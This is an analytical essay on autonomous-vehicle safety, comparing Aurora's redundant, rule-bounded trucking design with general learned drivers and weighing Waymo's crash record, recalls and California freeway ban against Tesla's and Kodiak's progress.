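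The invariants, like any rule, are only as reliable as the software's perception. If the software places the road edge a metre too far to the right, the truck can satisfy the rule while its wheels are in the gravel. Bagnell accepts that transparency has limits, since engineers may learn that the system identified the light as red without learning why.

### Duplicate steering, brakes, power and computers

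If the power steering fails in an ordinary truck, a strong driver can still turn the wheel, but a driverless truck has no one to do so. Aurora's head of hardware, Sandor Barna, told FreightWaves that if a truck had only one steering or braking control and it failed, Aurora could not control the vehicle "no matter how safe our system was". The truck's manufacturer therefore has to supply duplicate controls, because good driving software cannot replace them.

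Aurora lists redundant steering, braking, power management, energy storage, communication and computing, along with the units that control the truck's motion. Torc, which develops autonomous trucks with Daimler, describes a design that has several brake controllers with a pneumatic backup, several servo motors that can steer after an electronic or hydraulic failure, and a second communication network. The power supply matters as much as any of these, because two steering motors powered by one cable will both stop if the cable breaks.

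Some invented figures show why separation matters. Suppose each of two steering systems fails once in 100,000 hours, and the truck needs two minutes to reach the shoulder after a failure. If the failures are independent, the first system fails and the second follows within two minutes about once in 300 billion hours. But if 1 per cent of the first system's failures also disable the second, the truck loses all steering once in 10 million hours, about 30,000 times as often. Aurora describes the chance that a single cause will disable a part and its backup as "very small". Its safety case therefore needs good evidence for that claim even more than for each part's reliability.

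A backup can also fail before anyone needs it. FreightWaves' *Nobody Is Asking the Hard Questions About What Happens When an Autonomous Truck Breaks Down* raises this objection and notes that testing such systems takes specialised technicians at service hubs that do not yet exist along most future routes. If a mechanic tests the second steering system every 1,000 hours, and nothing else would reveal a failure, a failure will go unnoticed for 500 hours on average. In the same example, these unnoticed failures alone would leave the truck without steering about once in 20 million hours. Testing the backup more often, or having a computer test it during every trip, would reduce the risk.

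### Finding the fault and stopping

Duplicate parts help only if the truck detects that one has failed. Aurora's fault management system monitors the software, sensors and vehicle, assesses how serious a fault is, and selects a response such as slowing down or pulling over. Aurora's *Capability spotlight* (2022) describes a test on a public highway in Texas in which an operator cut off the data from the front centre lidar, a laser scanner that measures distance. The system identified the missing data and determined that the loss could be a critical risk. The truck switched on its hazard lights, slowed, searched for a wide enough shoulder and stopped there. Aurora's trucks were completing dozens of such tests a day.

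A lidar that keeps sending data but measures every distance 5 per cent too long would be harder to detect than one that stops sending data. Comparing the lidar with the cameras and radar may expose the error, but mud or heavy spray can degrade all of them at once.

Aurora aims to stop a failing truck outside the flow of traffic. Where possible, the truck leaves the highway for a chosen spot on a frontage road, because a busy shoulder is itself dangerous. If the fault clears after the truck has stopped, a remote specialist may allow it to continue. The specialists can view the truck's sensor data and suggest what to do, but they cannot drive it. The truck follows a suggestion only if it can do so safely. If the data link fails, the truck may be stranded, but it still controls its own steering and brakes.

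A stranded driverless truck is a danger to other road users. FreightWaves describes a hypothetical 80,000-pound truck stopped on a dark interstate shoulder at 2 a.m., with nobody in the cab to put out warning triangles and a support vehicle 45 minutes away. Federal regulators have since allowed warning beacons on the cab in place of triangles, but someone still has to reach the truck and move it.

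### The record on the road

Aurora closed its first driverless safety case and began regular deliveries between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025. It had driven 1,200 miles without a driver by the time of its announcement, but less than three weeks later a person was back in the driver's seat.

Aurora moved an observer, who had been riding in the back on some trips, to the front at the request of the truck manufacturer PACCAR. Urmson (2025) explained in *Updating Our Driverless Operations* on 16 May that PACCAR was concerned about "certain prototype parts" in the base vehicle. He was confident that safety did not require the change, and cited nearly 10,000 requirements and 2.7 million tests. He said the observer would not operate the vehicle, although Insurance Journal's *Driverless Trucking Firm Aurora Puts Human Back in Driver's Seat* (2025) reported that the person could intervene if needed.

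Axios' *Aurora's driverless trucks have a human observer behind the wheel again* (2025) noted that Urmson did not elaborate on the parts and that PACCAR declined to comment, so outsiders cannot judge who was right. If the parts belonged to the steering or brakes, PACCAR's concern bore directly on the fail-safe claim. If they had little to do with stopping safely, the request may have reflected a manufacturer's general caution about prototypes. PACCAR, which built the truck, still wanted a person in the seat after Aurora had declared its safety case complete.

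Aurora kept adding miles with observers on board. It passed 100,000 miles in October 2025, when it also opened a second driverless route, from Fort Worth to El Paso. In July 2026 it launched second-generation trucks with no observer. FreightWaves reported that these were International trucks, which the manufacturing firm Roush had fitted with Aurora's hardware and redundant systems. It also reported that Aurora had closed a new safety case for them. According to the bank Morgan Stanley, PACCAR and Volvo had still not fully approved operation without an observer. Aurora removed the observer by switching to another maker's truck, without any visible change in PACCAR's position.

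Aurora had logged nearly 440,000 driverless miles by the end of June 2026, just before that launch. On 8 October it claimed more than 500,000, Financial Express reported. Older trucks with observers may have driven some of the additional miles, which come to a little over 60,000. Someone was therefore probably in the cab for most of Aurora's "driverless" miles. Those miles are still good evidence of how the system drives if the observer never touched the controls. They are weaker evidence about trucks with an empty cab, because the record leaves out any crash that an observer prevented by stepping in.

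Kodiak, another American developer, is removing human observers from its trucks one setting at a time. It runs driverless trucks in the Permian Basin, an oil region in Texas and New Mexico, but kept a safety observer aboard for the more than 1,300 loads it hauled for the furniture retailer IKEA over four years. In October 2026, Kodiak said runs for IKEA with no human in the cab were "only months away", according to Land Line's *Expect to see more driverless trucks in 2027*.

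### What this position gives up

The largest disadvantage of Aurora's design compared with Starsky's is that it is more complicated. Aurora's engineers can read the invariants, but they have no list of rules for when the truck will change lanes, so they have to infer this from tests of a learned model. The hardware is more complicated too, and the engineers need evidence that every duplicate part works and will not fail together with its partner. Supporters of Starsky's approach could fairly say that Aurora has replaced one hard claim about a person with several hundred claims about a machine. Aurora answers that engineers can test the machine's response to a lost sensor dozens of times a day.

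The domain also remains narrow, which is a point in favor of developers who want a system that can drive almost anywhere. Urmson expects Aurora's system to spread readily across the country because the rules of the road are mostly the same everywhere. Aurora's growth from one route to 10 in about a year gives his view some support, but all 10 are in the Sun Belt, where a company can suspend trips until ice clears. Aurora reviews its safety case whenever it adds a route or capability, and it would need new evidence before sending a truck that can drive from Dallas to Houston across Minnesota in January.

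## The case for a general learned driver

Supporters of a general learned driver think developers such as Aurora are wrong to collect new evidence for each new region. They would rather train one system on enough varied driving that it can handle roads and events its developers never planned for. Tesla and the British company Wayve hold this view most strongly, and the chip maker Nvidia develops models for the same purpose. Waymo also relies on learning from large amounts of data, but it opens its robotaxi service one city at a time.

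### Situations that nobody listed

In October 2023 a hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company. The robotaxi stopped, then drove on and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

No practical operating domain for a city taxi would have excluded this crash, because it could happen on any street with cars and pedestrians. A rule such as "After a collision, clear the lane" is right for most crashes but could make this kind worse, because the car would move with somebody under it. Engineers can write an exception, but only after they have thought of the case.

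A learned system may handle an event that nobody foresaw, even if its training data don't include that exact event. Suppose the data contain thousands of scenes in which a person close to the car disappeared from view and the driver waited for them to reappear. The system may then wait when a person disappears under the bonnet. But it may instead have learned to wait only when a parked van hides the person. Engineers have to test the case to find out, so somebody has to think of it first. The developer therefore can't easily prove in advance that the system will handle an unforeseen event.

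Supporters also argue that hand-written rules become harder to verify as their number grows. "Do not cross a solid line" and "leave a cyclist 1.5 metres" are easy to test separately. If a cyclist swerves towards the car on a narrow road, the car may have to break one of these rules, so engineers need another rule to decide which. Twenty rules make 190 pairs that might conflict, and 200 rules make 19,900.

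Even a simple check can cause a crash. In October 2021, a test car belonging to the developer Pony.ai hit a centre divider and a traffic sign less than 2.5 seconds after its automated driving system shut down. According to an account quoted by the California State Assembly, the cause was a diagnostic function that could mistake a harmless rounding difference for an error in the car's location.

This argument is strongest against a planner that tries to cover all driving with rules. Starsky kept its software small by leaving most decisions out of it, and many pairs of rules never apply at the same time. The millions of numerical weights in a neural network also interact, and engineers cannot read them as rules.

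The benefit of gathering evidence faster is easier to quantify. Suppose an event occurs once in 10 million miles. Ten trucks that each cover 100,000 miles a year on one highway will encounter it about once a decade, while a fleet that drives a million miles a day will encounter it about every ten days. Engineers can use each encounter for training or testing. However, the miles have to resemble the conditions in question, so a large fleet in Phoenix will provide very little evidence about driving on black ice.

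### How a learned planner works

*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models that Waymo researchers built to study how performance grows with data and computing power. The models predict the next small movement of each road user, much as a language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of a word.

The input comes from perception software and includes the position, speed, heading and size of nearby road users over the past 5 seconds, the shape of the road and the state of the traffic lights. The model then predicts the next 11 seconds for eight road users together, one of which can be the automated car. It divides each path into short steps and chooses each step from a fixed list of movements, called motion tokens. The probability of a complete future is:

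P(A₁, …, A_T | S) = ∏ₜ ∏ₘ P(aₜ,ₘ | A₁, …, Aₜ₋₁, S)

S is the scene, Aₜ is the set of movements of all eight road users at step *t*, and aₜ,ₘ is the movement of road user *m* at that step. Each movement depends on all eight users' earlier movements. If a truck begins to brake in one step, the car behind it can respond in the next. The model can therefore represent a merge in which two drivers react to each other, which it could not do if it predicted each path separately.

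To train the model, engineers show it a recorded scene and compare its prediction with what happened next. If the driver eased off the accelerator and the model had given that movement a probability of 20 per cent, the penalty is −ln(0.2), or 1.61. At 50 per cent, it would be 0.69. Training adjusts the weights to make the recorded movement more likely, so the model learns when to ease off without engineers writing a rule for it.

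During training the model always continues from the recorded movements, so its mistakes never build up. A model that steers 10 centimetres too far left every second would be only 10 centimetres off at each comparison, but it could be a metre off after driving by itself for 10 seconds. Baniodeh and colleagues therefore also ran closed-loop tests, in which the model drives in a simulator and its earlier decisions affect the situations it faces later. Models with a lower training penalty also drove better in these tests.

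The penalty fell as a power law of the computing power used in training, which means each tenfold increase brought the same proportional improvement. This makes progress predictable but expensive. If, for illustration, each tenfold increase removed 20 per cent of the avoidable error, halving that error would take more than 1,000 times the computing power. This result is compatible with Seltz-Axmacher's complaint that machine learning was becoming exponentially more expensive to improve, but his opponents expect to be able to afford the computing power.

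Baniodeh and colleagues found that, as computing power increased, it was best to grow the model about 1.5 times as fast as the amount of data. In their fits, the best use of ten times the computing power was to train a model about four times as large on somewhat less than three times the data. For the same amount of training computation, the best driving model was only about one-fiftieth the size of the best language model. They suggest that driving models need more data to capture uncommon kinds of driving. The small size helps because the model has to run on a computer in the car.

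Their training set contained 447,000 hours (5.6 million miles) of driving by Waymo's safety drivers and excluded miles driven by software. An event that occurs once in 10 million miles would more likely than not be missing from it. Rare events also have little effect on the average penalty. If stopped school buses appeared in one training example in 100,000, the model could handle them badly and still score well. Developers therefore need to search for such scenes deliberately, which brings back part of the work of listing hazards.

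Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) uses a vision-language-action model, a network that connects images and language to driving actions, and has it reason about rare situations to tackle them. If a ball rolled into the road, such a model might reason that a child could follow and that the car should slow down. Its developers first improved its general understanding of driving scenes, then taught it to produce driving actions, and finally strengthened its reasoning and made its actions match that reasoning more closely. They also built a dataset of causal reasoning about driving.

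Written reasons could help engineers trace a bad decision, which is hard with an ordinary end-to-end network. But a sensible sentence about a child does not prove that the model slowed down because of the child. Engineers would have to change the scene, for example by removing the ball, and check that both the reason and the path change as they should.

Tesla and Wayve favour end-to-end networks that learn to drive from camera images. Such a network doesn't have to reduce the scene to a fixed list of objects, so it can use details the list would leave out, such as a pedestrian's glance over the shoulder.

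None of these designs is itself evidence that a car can drive safely without a human driver. Baniodeh and colleagues tested research models on recordings and in simulation, and did not describe the full system in Waymo's robotaxis. *Alpamayo-R1* is also a research model. Among the four developers, Waymo has by far the longest record of driving with nobody at the wheel, and Tesla has begun to build one.

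### Waymo's crash record on surface streets

Waymo's own researchers wrote its most recent peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025). It covered 56.7 million driverless miles and sorted crashes into 11 types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, according to the review of earlier work in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). The later study examined the mix of crashes across all American operators that file federal reports, and its own findings are consistent with that result, although it does not estimate crash rates.

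Waymo has since applied the peer-reviewed method to 271.3 million miles driven up to June 2026 in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The newer figures have not been peer-reviewed.

| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
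| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

The human benchmark comes from police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo weights the benchmark towards the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It also raises the human rate for reported injuries, because American drivers fail to report about 32 per cent of injury crashes to the police. It does not adjust the human rates for crashes that cause serious injuries or deploy airbags.

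The result for serious injuries depends on very few crashes. Waymo's figures imply about 3, where human drivers would have had about 58. If chance were the only source of error, a 95 per cent confidence interval would run from a reduction of roughly 85 per cent to one of 99 per cent. For crashes with any reported injury, of which Waymo had about 182 and human drivers would have had about 1,023, the interval would run from about 79 to 85 per cent. These intervals leave out errors in the human benchmark, such as a wrong estimate of how many crashes people fail to report.

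An outside study supports the main finding. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared Waymo with human drivers in *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which is funded by American car insurers. They had submitted it to a journal but published it before peer review. Companies report many minor crashes that an ordinary driver would ignore, so the researchers read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police.

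The study counted 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles between 2021 and 2024, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower (95 per cent confidence interval, 60 to 75 per cent). It was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3 per cent higher, but Waymo had only two crashes there. The study's judgements were independent, but it used mileage supplied by Waymo because no federal rule requires companies to publish it.

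Waymo's results also vary by type of crash. Its cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91 per cent less often than human drivers did. They were hit from behind 40 per cent less often than human-driven cars, but this difference could be due to chance. Waymo's cars collided with cyclists at a slightly higher rate than human drivers did, although three crashes are too few to support a conclusion.

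Teoh and colleagues give several reasons for caution. Almost half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8 per cent of the human crashes, so some of the difference may come from slower roads. About half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, so fewer people could be hurt. The human average also includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so a lower rate does not show that Waymo drives as well as a careful person.

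Even with these limits, both comparisons found large reductions, though they counted crashes differently. This is strong evidence that a driverless car can handle city streets, but weaker evidence that it could drive anywhere. Analysts cautioned that Waymo's record comes only from urban roads the company had mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Waymo itself judges whether its cars are safe enough in a safety case completed before release, and uses the crash figures afterwards to check that judgement rather than as proof of safety.

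### School buses and flooded roads

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus flashing its red lights and wait until the lights go off. Some Waymo cars slowed or stopped, then drove past while the lights were still flashing or the bus's stop arm was still out. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that Austin's school district documented 19 violations. In one, a car stopped briefly and then moved off while a student was crossing the street. Schools in Atlanta recorded six more violations.

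Waymo announced a recall of more than 3,000 vehicles in December 2025. It said a software update, which it had finished installing by mid-November, would keep the cars stationary. But the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, said most of the violations came after the update. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 vehicles to find out why the violations had continued and whether the remedy was adequate.

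Lawmakers had foreseen the situation of a stopped school bus and written a rule for it, and Waymo knew about the specific failure when it tried to fix it. The case therefore counts against the hope that a system with enough driving experience will learn the important rules by itself. Supporters of explicit rules could reasonably argue that engineers should make "stay stopped while the red lights flash" an explicit rule and test it separately.

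The rule might not have been enough, though. If a passing van hides the lights for two seconds and the software treats them as off, the car can obey the rule and still pull away. NHTSA had not yet determined the cause of the violations, so we can't tell from them whether perception, prediction or planning was at fault.

The violations also show a limit of the crash comparison. A car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone adds nothing to Waymo's crash rate, even if a child was a few steps from its path. A fleet can have far fewer crashes than human drivers and still repeatedly do something dangerous that takes a long time to show up in crash counts.

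Waymo also recalled more than 3,000 vehicles because a software problem had led some of them to drive into standing water, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*. Floods are difficult because a camera shows mainly the surface, and water 5 centimetres deep can look much like water 50 centimetres deep, which can stall or float a car. A human driver may recognise the dip in the road or notice that other cars are turning back. A learned system could use the same clues if its training data contain enough examples.

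A domain limit does not avoid this problem either. Waymo can suspend service when forecasters warn of heavy rain, but a burst water main can flood a street on a dry day. The car then has to detect the water to determine that it has left its domain.

The California State Assembly reported that Waymo vehicles stopped on the roads when a large power cut put out traffic signals in San Francisco in December 2025, and that the company later updated the software to handle such conditions better. Cars with the same software are likely to hesitate in the same way at the same time, whereas human drivers vary in how they respond to a dark traffic light. The developer can also correct every car with one update, although the school-bus recall shows that the update may not work.

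### Tesla's robotaxis and their monitors

Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with a safety monitor in the front passenger seat of each car to intervene when needed. In January 2026 it began carrying passengers with no monitor in the car, as described in Geo News' *Elon Musk's Tesla robotaxi expanded to Austin without human safety drivers*. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said that only a small number of cars ran without monitors and that the larger fleet still had them.

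Observers saw other cars following these first unmonitored robotaxis. BGR's *Tesla's Robotaxis No Longer Have Safety Drivers In This US City* mentions claims that the monitors had moved into those cars, but nobody had officially confirmed what the cars were for. If the people in them could stop the robotaxi, it still had human backup even with its front seat empty.

Tesla seems to have removed the monitors from its Austin robotaxis by August. Bonk (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*, reported that a crowdsourced tracker had recorded 170 rides in 54 cars, all without a monitor. This is good evidence that unmonitored rides had become normal there, but it does not prove that every car had lost its monitor, since volunteers recorded the rides and Tesla had not confirmed the change. It is also not evidence about Tesla's service in other cities.

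In September Tesla claimed a million miles of unsupervised driving, about 200 million fewer than Waymo, according to TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait*. Human drivers in Waymo's areas have a serious-injury crash about once every 5 million miles, so even a million miles without a crash would be very weak evidence of how often Tesla's cars will seriously hurt someone. Tesla also launched the Cybercab, a car designed as a robotaxi, in Austin. NHTSA opened an investigation into it one day later, the Los Angeles Times reported.

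Tesla has far more miles from customers who supervise its software in their own cars. Those miles can supply rare scenes for training, which is an advantage of selling the system widely. But they are poor evidence of how safe the software would be with nobody in the driver's seat, for the same reason that Aurora's miles with an observer aboard are.

### What the restriction is for

The leading robotaxi services also restrict where they drive. Waymo serves a bounded area in each city. In July 2026 it was preparing to operate without a specialist behind the wheel in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa, at first with only employees as passengers. It was still testing a new vehicle, the Hyundai IONIQ 5, with a specialist aboard. The five cities in its crash record get almost no snow, so the record provides no evidence of how its cars will perform in a Denver winter.

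Starsky restricted its vehicles to shorten the list of driving tasks. Waymo's cars have to perform nearly every task that city driving requires, and remote staff only advise them. Waymo limits its service to where it has enough evidence to offer it, and it expects to move those limits as it collects more.

A restricted operating domain lets a developer use general software before it has evidence for every place the software might work. A developer that expects its network to drive anywhere could still start in one part of Austin, where engineers can study mistakes and stop the service if necessary. It would disagree with Starsky about how soon to widen the domain and whether to write software only for that domain.

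Regulators can also impose a limit. California requires each developer to declare its operating domain. Since April 2026, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles has been able to restrict that domain by area, road type, weather or hours of operation. Before that, the department's only formal penalty was to suspend or revoke the whole permit. When the department barred Waymo from the state's freeways in 2026, the company could still carry passengers on surface streets.

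## Whether highways remove the hard cases

Starsky designed its trucks on the premise that highways are easier to drive than the streets at either end of a trip. In November 2026, California's regulator barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways but let them stay on city streets. Both decisions can make sense, because a highway presents fewer kinds of hazard than a street but gives a vehicle less time and room to deal with each one.

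### What a highway leaves out

Freeway driving involves few of the turns across traffic and predictions about what pedestrians will do that make driving hard for a robotaxi. All traffic on one side of the barrier travels in the same direction, the lanes are wide, and the curves are gentle.

Interstates also have lower death rates. By federal estimates, about 1.2 people died per 100 million vehicle miles on American roads in 2024, and the interstate rate has for years been roughly half the rate for all roads. Rural interstates have more deaths per mile than urban ones, but fewer than other rural roads.

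A low death rate among human drivers on highways is only indirect evidence of how safely software would drive there. Part of the low rate comes from the road itself, since a barrier prevents most head-on collisions for human drivers and automated trucks alike. But people also cope well on highways because they recognise a row of cones or a police roadblock almost without effort, and a machine may not. The low rate also makes human safety harder to match. At 0.6 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers cover about 170 million miles per death, and automated trucks would have to do the same to be as safe on the same roads.

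The average also does not reflect how unevenly the difficulty is distributed. A truck may do little more than hold its lane for hours, then meet a closed lane, a van braking hard and a worker beside the cones, all within a few hundred metres.

### How far ahead a truck has to see

Suppose a truck at 65 miles per hour, or 29 metres per second, takes 0.5 seconds to recognise an obstacle and apply the brakes, and then slows by 4 metres per second every second. Its stopping distance is:

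29 × 0.5 + 29² ÷ (2 × 4) = 14.5 + 105 ≈ 120 metres

At 25 miles per hour the same truck needs only 21 metres, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed.

Makers of long-range lidar commonly advertise ranges of 200 to 300 metres, which would leave the truck 80 to 180 metres to spare, or roughly 3 to 6 seconds. That margin is realistic for a stationary lorry but less so for a strip of black tyre, which reflects little light and lies almost flat. Seen from 200 metres, a piece of tyre 20 centimetres high spans less than 0.06 of a degree, so a scanner whose beams are a tenth of a degree apart may miss it. If the truck recognises the tyre only at 80 metres and can't steer round it, it will hit the tyre at about 40 miles per hour. If a wet road halves the truck's deceleration, it needs 225 metres to stop, which is more than the shorter advertised range.

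The truck's software has to identify objects while they are still far away, because braking for everything it can't identify would be dangerous. Hard braking for a patch of fresh tar could cause the vehicle behind to hit the truck, and a truck that has stopped in a live lane has to get moving again in fast traffic.

Speed also makes outside help less useful. Andrew Hawkins, transportation editor of The Verge, told the Arizona radio station KJZZ that highways leave a much slimmer margin for error than local roads, and that delays in reaching remote staff become a big issue at 70 miles per hour (*Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why*, 2026). A car at that speed travels 31 metres each second.

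### Waymo's year on the freeways

Waymo began offering driverless freeway rides to some passengers in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles on 12 November 2025. It was the first robotaxi company in the United States to do so, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (2025). Waymo extended the service to Miami in May 2026 and to Austin in September, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

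In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo told the federal regulator, NHTSA, that on 11 April one of its cars in Phoenix drove past signs announcing a closed ramp and into a freeway construction zone. Five more cars did the same on 19 April. Road crews had planned all these closures in advance. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it learned of closures and responded to them.

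On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane and into active construction lanes. Elliot Slade, a passenger in a robotaxi that drove through a construction zone that month, told CBS News that there were construction signs, lights and police in the distance, "and it sped up". In a post reproduced in Barmann (2026), *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*, he wrote that the car had swerved around huge trucks and sped away from the police. This is one frightened passenger's account, but it agrees with Waymo's statement that the defect could cause a car to enter a construction zone and drive through it "at speed".

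Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May, and on 8 June its safety board decided to recall 3,871 vehicles. The company said the software might fail to recognise the construction zone, give too much priority to avoiding another hazard on the freeway, or both. Waymo didn't name the other hazards, but a car avoiding a swerving truck, for example, might steer into the empty lane beyond the cones.

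The update improved recognition of construction zones, ranked them higher against other hazards, and made a car slow down when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to catch planned closures earlier and to let remote staff give more help to a car that had entered one. It reported that it began to resume freeway operations on 25 June and had updated every driverless vehicle by 29 June. The public seems to have waited longer, since *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reported the return on 29 July, and a day later Barmann expected the cars back on Bay Area freeways within days. The June date may refer to driving without paying passengers.

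By October, Waymo's cars were entering closed lanes again. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes a later recall notice that lists at least eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November. These probably include one on 5 November, when three cars drove into an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. On 6 November, Waymo updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". Three days later, three more cars entered lanes that road crews had closed with cones.

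Also on 6 November, a Waymo met a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. In a traffic break, police cars drive slowly across all the lanes to hold back the traffic behind them. The Waymo tried to get past and briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked it, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) describes video of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

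California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways on 11 November. It called the operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that the construction-zone entry had happened despite earlier restrictions and corrective actions (ABC Audio, 2026). Before the cars can return, Waymo has to show that they can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations. The company suspended rides in all five freeway markets the same day, although the order applied only in California. A spokesperson said freeway testing would continue with specialists behind the wheel (Kelety, 2026).

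On 19 November, Waymo filed two more recalls. One covered manual traffic control at intersections, and Waymo had finished that update on 6 November. The other covered closed freeway lanes, and The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reported that the company was still working on the remedy. Each recall applied to 4,488 vehicles with either the fifth or the newer sixth generation of Waymo's system. On 30 November, Rivers reported that Waymo still had no fix for the closed lanes and was keeping the cars off freeways in the meantime.

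### How much the incidents prove

Potter reported that Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and stressed that nobody had been hurt. But the recall filings describe at least 24 entries, many of them in groups. Cars that share software tend to make the same kind of mistake, and seven did so on one day in May.

The lack of collisions is reassuring, but 24 entries are too few to show that the risk was small. Even if one entry in nine led to a collision on average, there would be a 6 per cent chance of seeing none in 24. The evidence is weaker still if several cars entered the same closure, because they may all have benefited from the same empty stretch of road.

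The incidents also don't show that Waymo's cars are more dangerous on freeways than on streets. Showing that would require the number of freeway miles they drove and the number of closures they passed correctly. A crash count alone isn't enough. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo vehicles were involved in 536 of the 572 crashes of autonomous vehicles in California by 19 November, but it doesn't give crashes per mile, and Waymo has by far the most driverless cars on the road.

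The incidents are good evidence for the narrower conclusion that Waymo still had a recurring problem on freeways a year after it began carrying passengers on them, despite its strong crash record on city streets. Waymo's comparison with human drivers could not have revealed this problem because its benchmark excludes freeways.

### Recognising the edge of the domain

A developer might respond by excluding roadworks from the operating domain. A closed lane then becomes a domain exit, and the truck has to stop or hand over before the first cone. The truck no longer has to follow temporary lane lines that contradict its map, keep away from workers or squeeze between barriers.

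A truck whose domain excludes closed lanes still has to recognise the closure, and Waymo named poor recognition as one of two causes of the spring entries. The exclusion would not remove the other cause, which was giving priority to a different hazard. If a truck's software treats a closed lane as an escape route, the truck can leave its domain while trying to avoid a collision. Writing an exclusion into the safety case would have done little by itself to prevent the entries Waymo described.

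Recognising a closure should be easier than driving through one, because the truck can react to any cone or orange sign without understanding the layout. But a truck that reacts to every cone will often stop for no reason. Suppose 200 trucks each make two trips a day and one trip in 50 meets an unannounced closure, so the fleet meets eight closures a day. If the trucks recognise 99 per cent of them, one truck enters a closed lane about every 12 days. Engineers could halve the misses by making the software more sensitive, but if that also caused a false alarm on one trip in 20, the fleet would make 20 unnecessary stops a day, and each stop on a highway carries some risk.

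Detecting a hazard is also of little use if the vehicle doesn't act on it. Waymo recalled cars that, on faster roads, could detect a lane that might be too flooded to cross and slow down without stopping (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). As a temporary remedy, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps by 20 April, according to NHTSA's acknowledgement of the recall. But in May it paused service in Georgia and Texas because its robotaxis were entering flooded streets, CBS News reported.

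Waymo could stop freeway rides everywhere on the day of California's order because a map shows its cars which roads are freeways. A map cannot show where a crew has just closed a lane. Gyllenhammar and colleagues described four ways to keep a vehicle inside its domain. Only measurement on the road can deal with a closure that appears after a truck has set off, and this method is also the hardest of the four to prove.

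### Whether a surveyed route would have helped

Starsky's supporters could fairly object that Waymo sent its cars over the freeway networks of whole metropolitan areas. A truck that repeatedly drives one surveyed highway has far fewer closures to track. Its operator could call the road authority every morning, or have someone drive the route before the first truck leaves. These checks would have helped more in some of the incidents than in others.

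| Date (2026) | Cars | What the cars met | Would advance notice have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | 6 | Planned closures in Phoenix, with signs at the ramps | Probably, if the notice identified the right ramp and time |
| 18 May | 7 | Lanes closed with cones for construction, Bay Area | Possibly, if the crews announced the work |
| 1 October to 6 November | At least 8 | Closed freeway lanes | For any that crews had planned and announced |
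| 6 November | 1 | Police holding back traffic on Interstate 280 | Almost certainly not |
| 9 November | 3 | Lanes closed with cones for construction | Possibly, though Waymo had just tried to reduce exposure to closures |

The April entries are the best evidence for the surveyed route, because the closures were known in advance and a dispatcher with an accurate list could have kept the cars away. The later entries weaken the case, because Waymo tried measures of this kind and more cars entered closed lanes after each one. It improved its awareness of closures after April and its handling of planned construction zones in June, and it tried to reduce its exposure again on 6 November. The filings don't show how many of the later closures appeared in any notice, so it is unclear whether the notices were missing, wrong or badly used.

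Even a perfect list goes out of date. A truck on a four-hour trip can set off before a crew decides to begin work early or close a second lane. An operator can send the truck new information during the trip, but somebody has to report the change first.

Under California's 2026 rules, police and fire crews can now create a boundary of this kind by sending a company an electronic request to keep its vehicles out of an area. The company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. A car at 65 miles per hour travels about 3.5 kilometres in that time. The request can protect an emergency scene from cars further away, but a car just behind the patrol cars has to recognise the traffic break by itself.

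Simple rules would have helped with part of the problem. An engineer can write "never cross a line of cones", rank it above comfort, and test that the planner obeys it. That could prevent a truck from choosing a closed lane as an escape route. But the rule applies only if the perception software has joined the separate cones into a line. If the cones stand 20 metres apart, a truck fits easily between any two of them. If passing traffic has knocked over two adjacent cones, the gap is 60 metres long and looks even more like an open lane.

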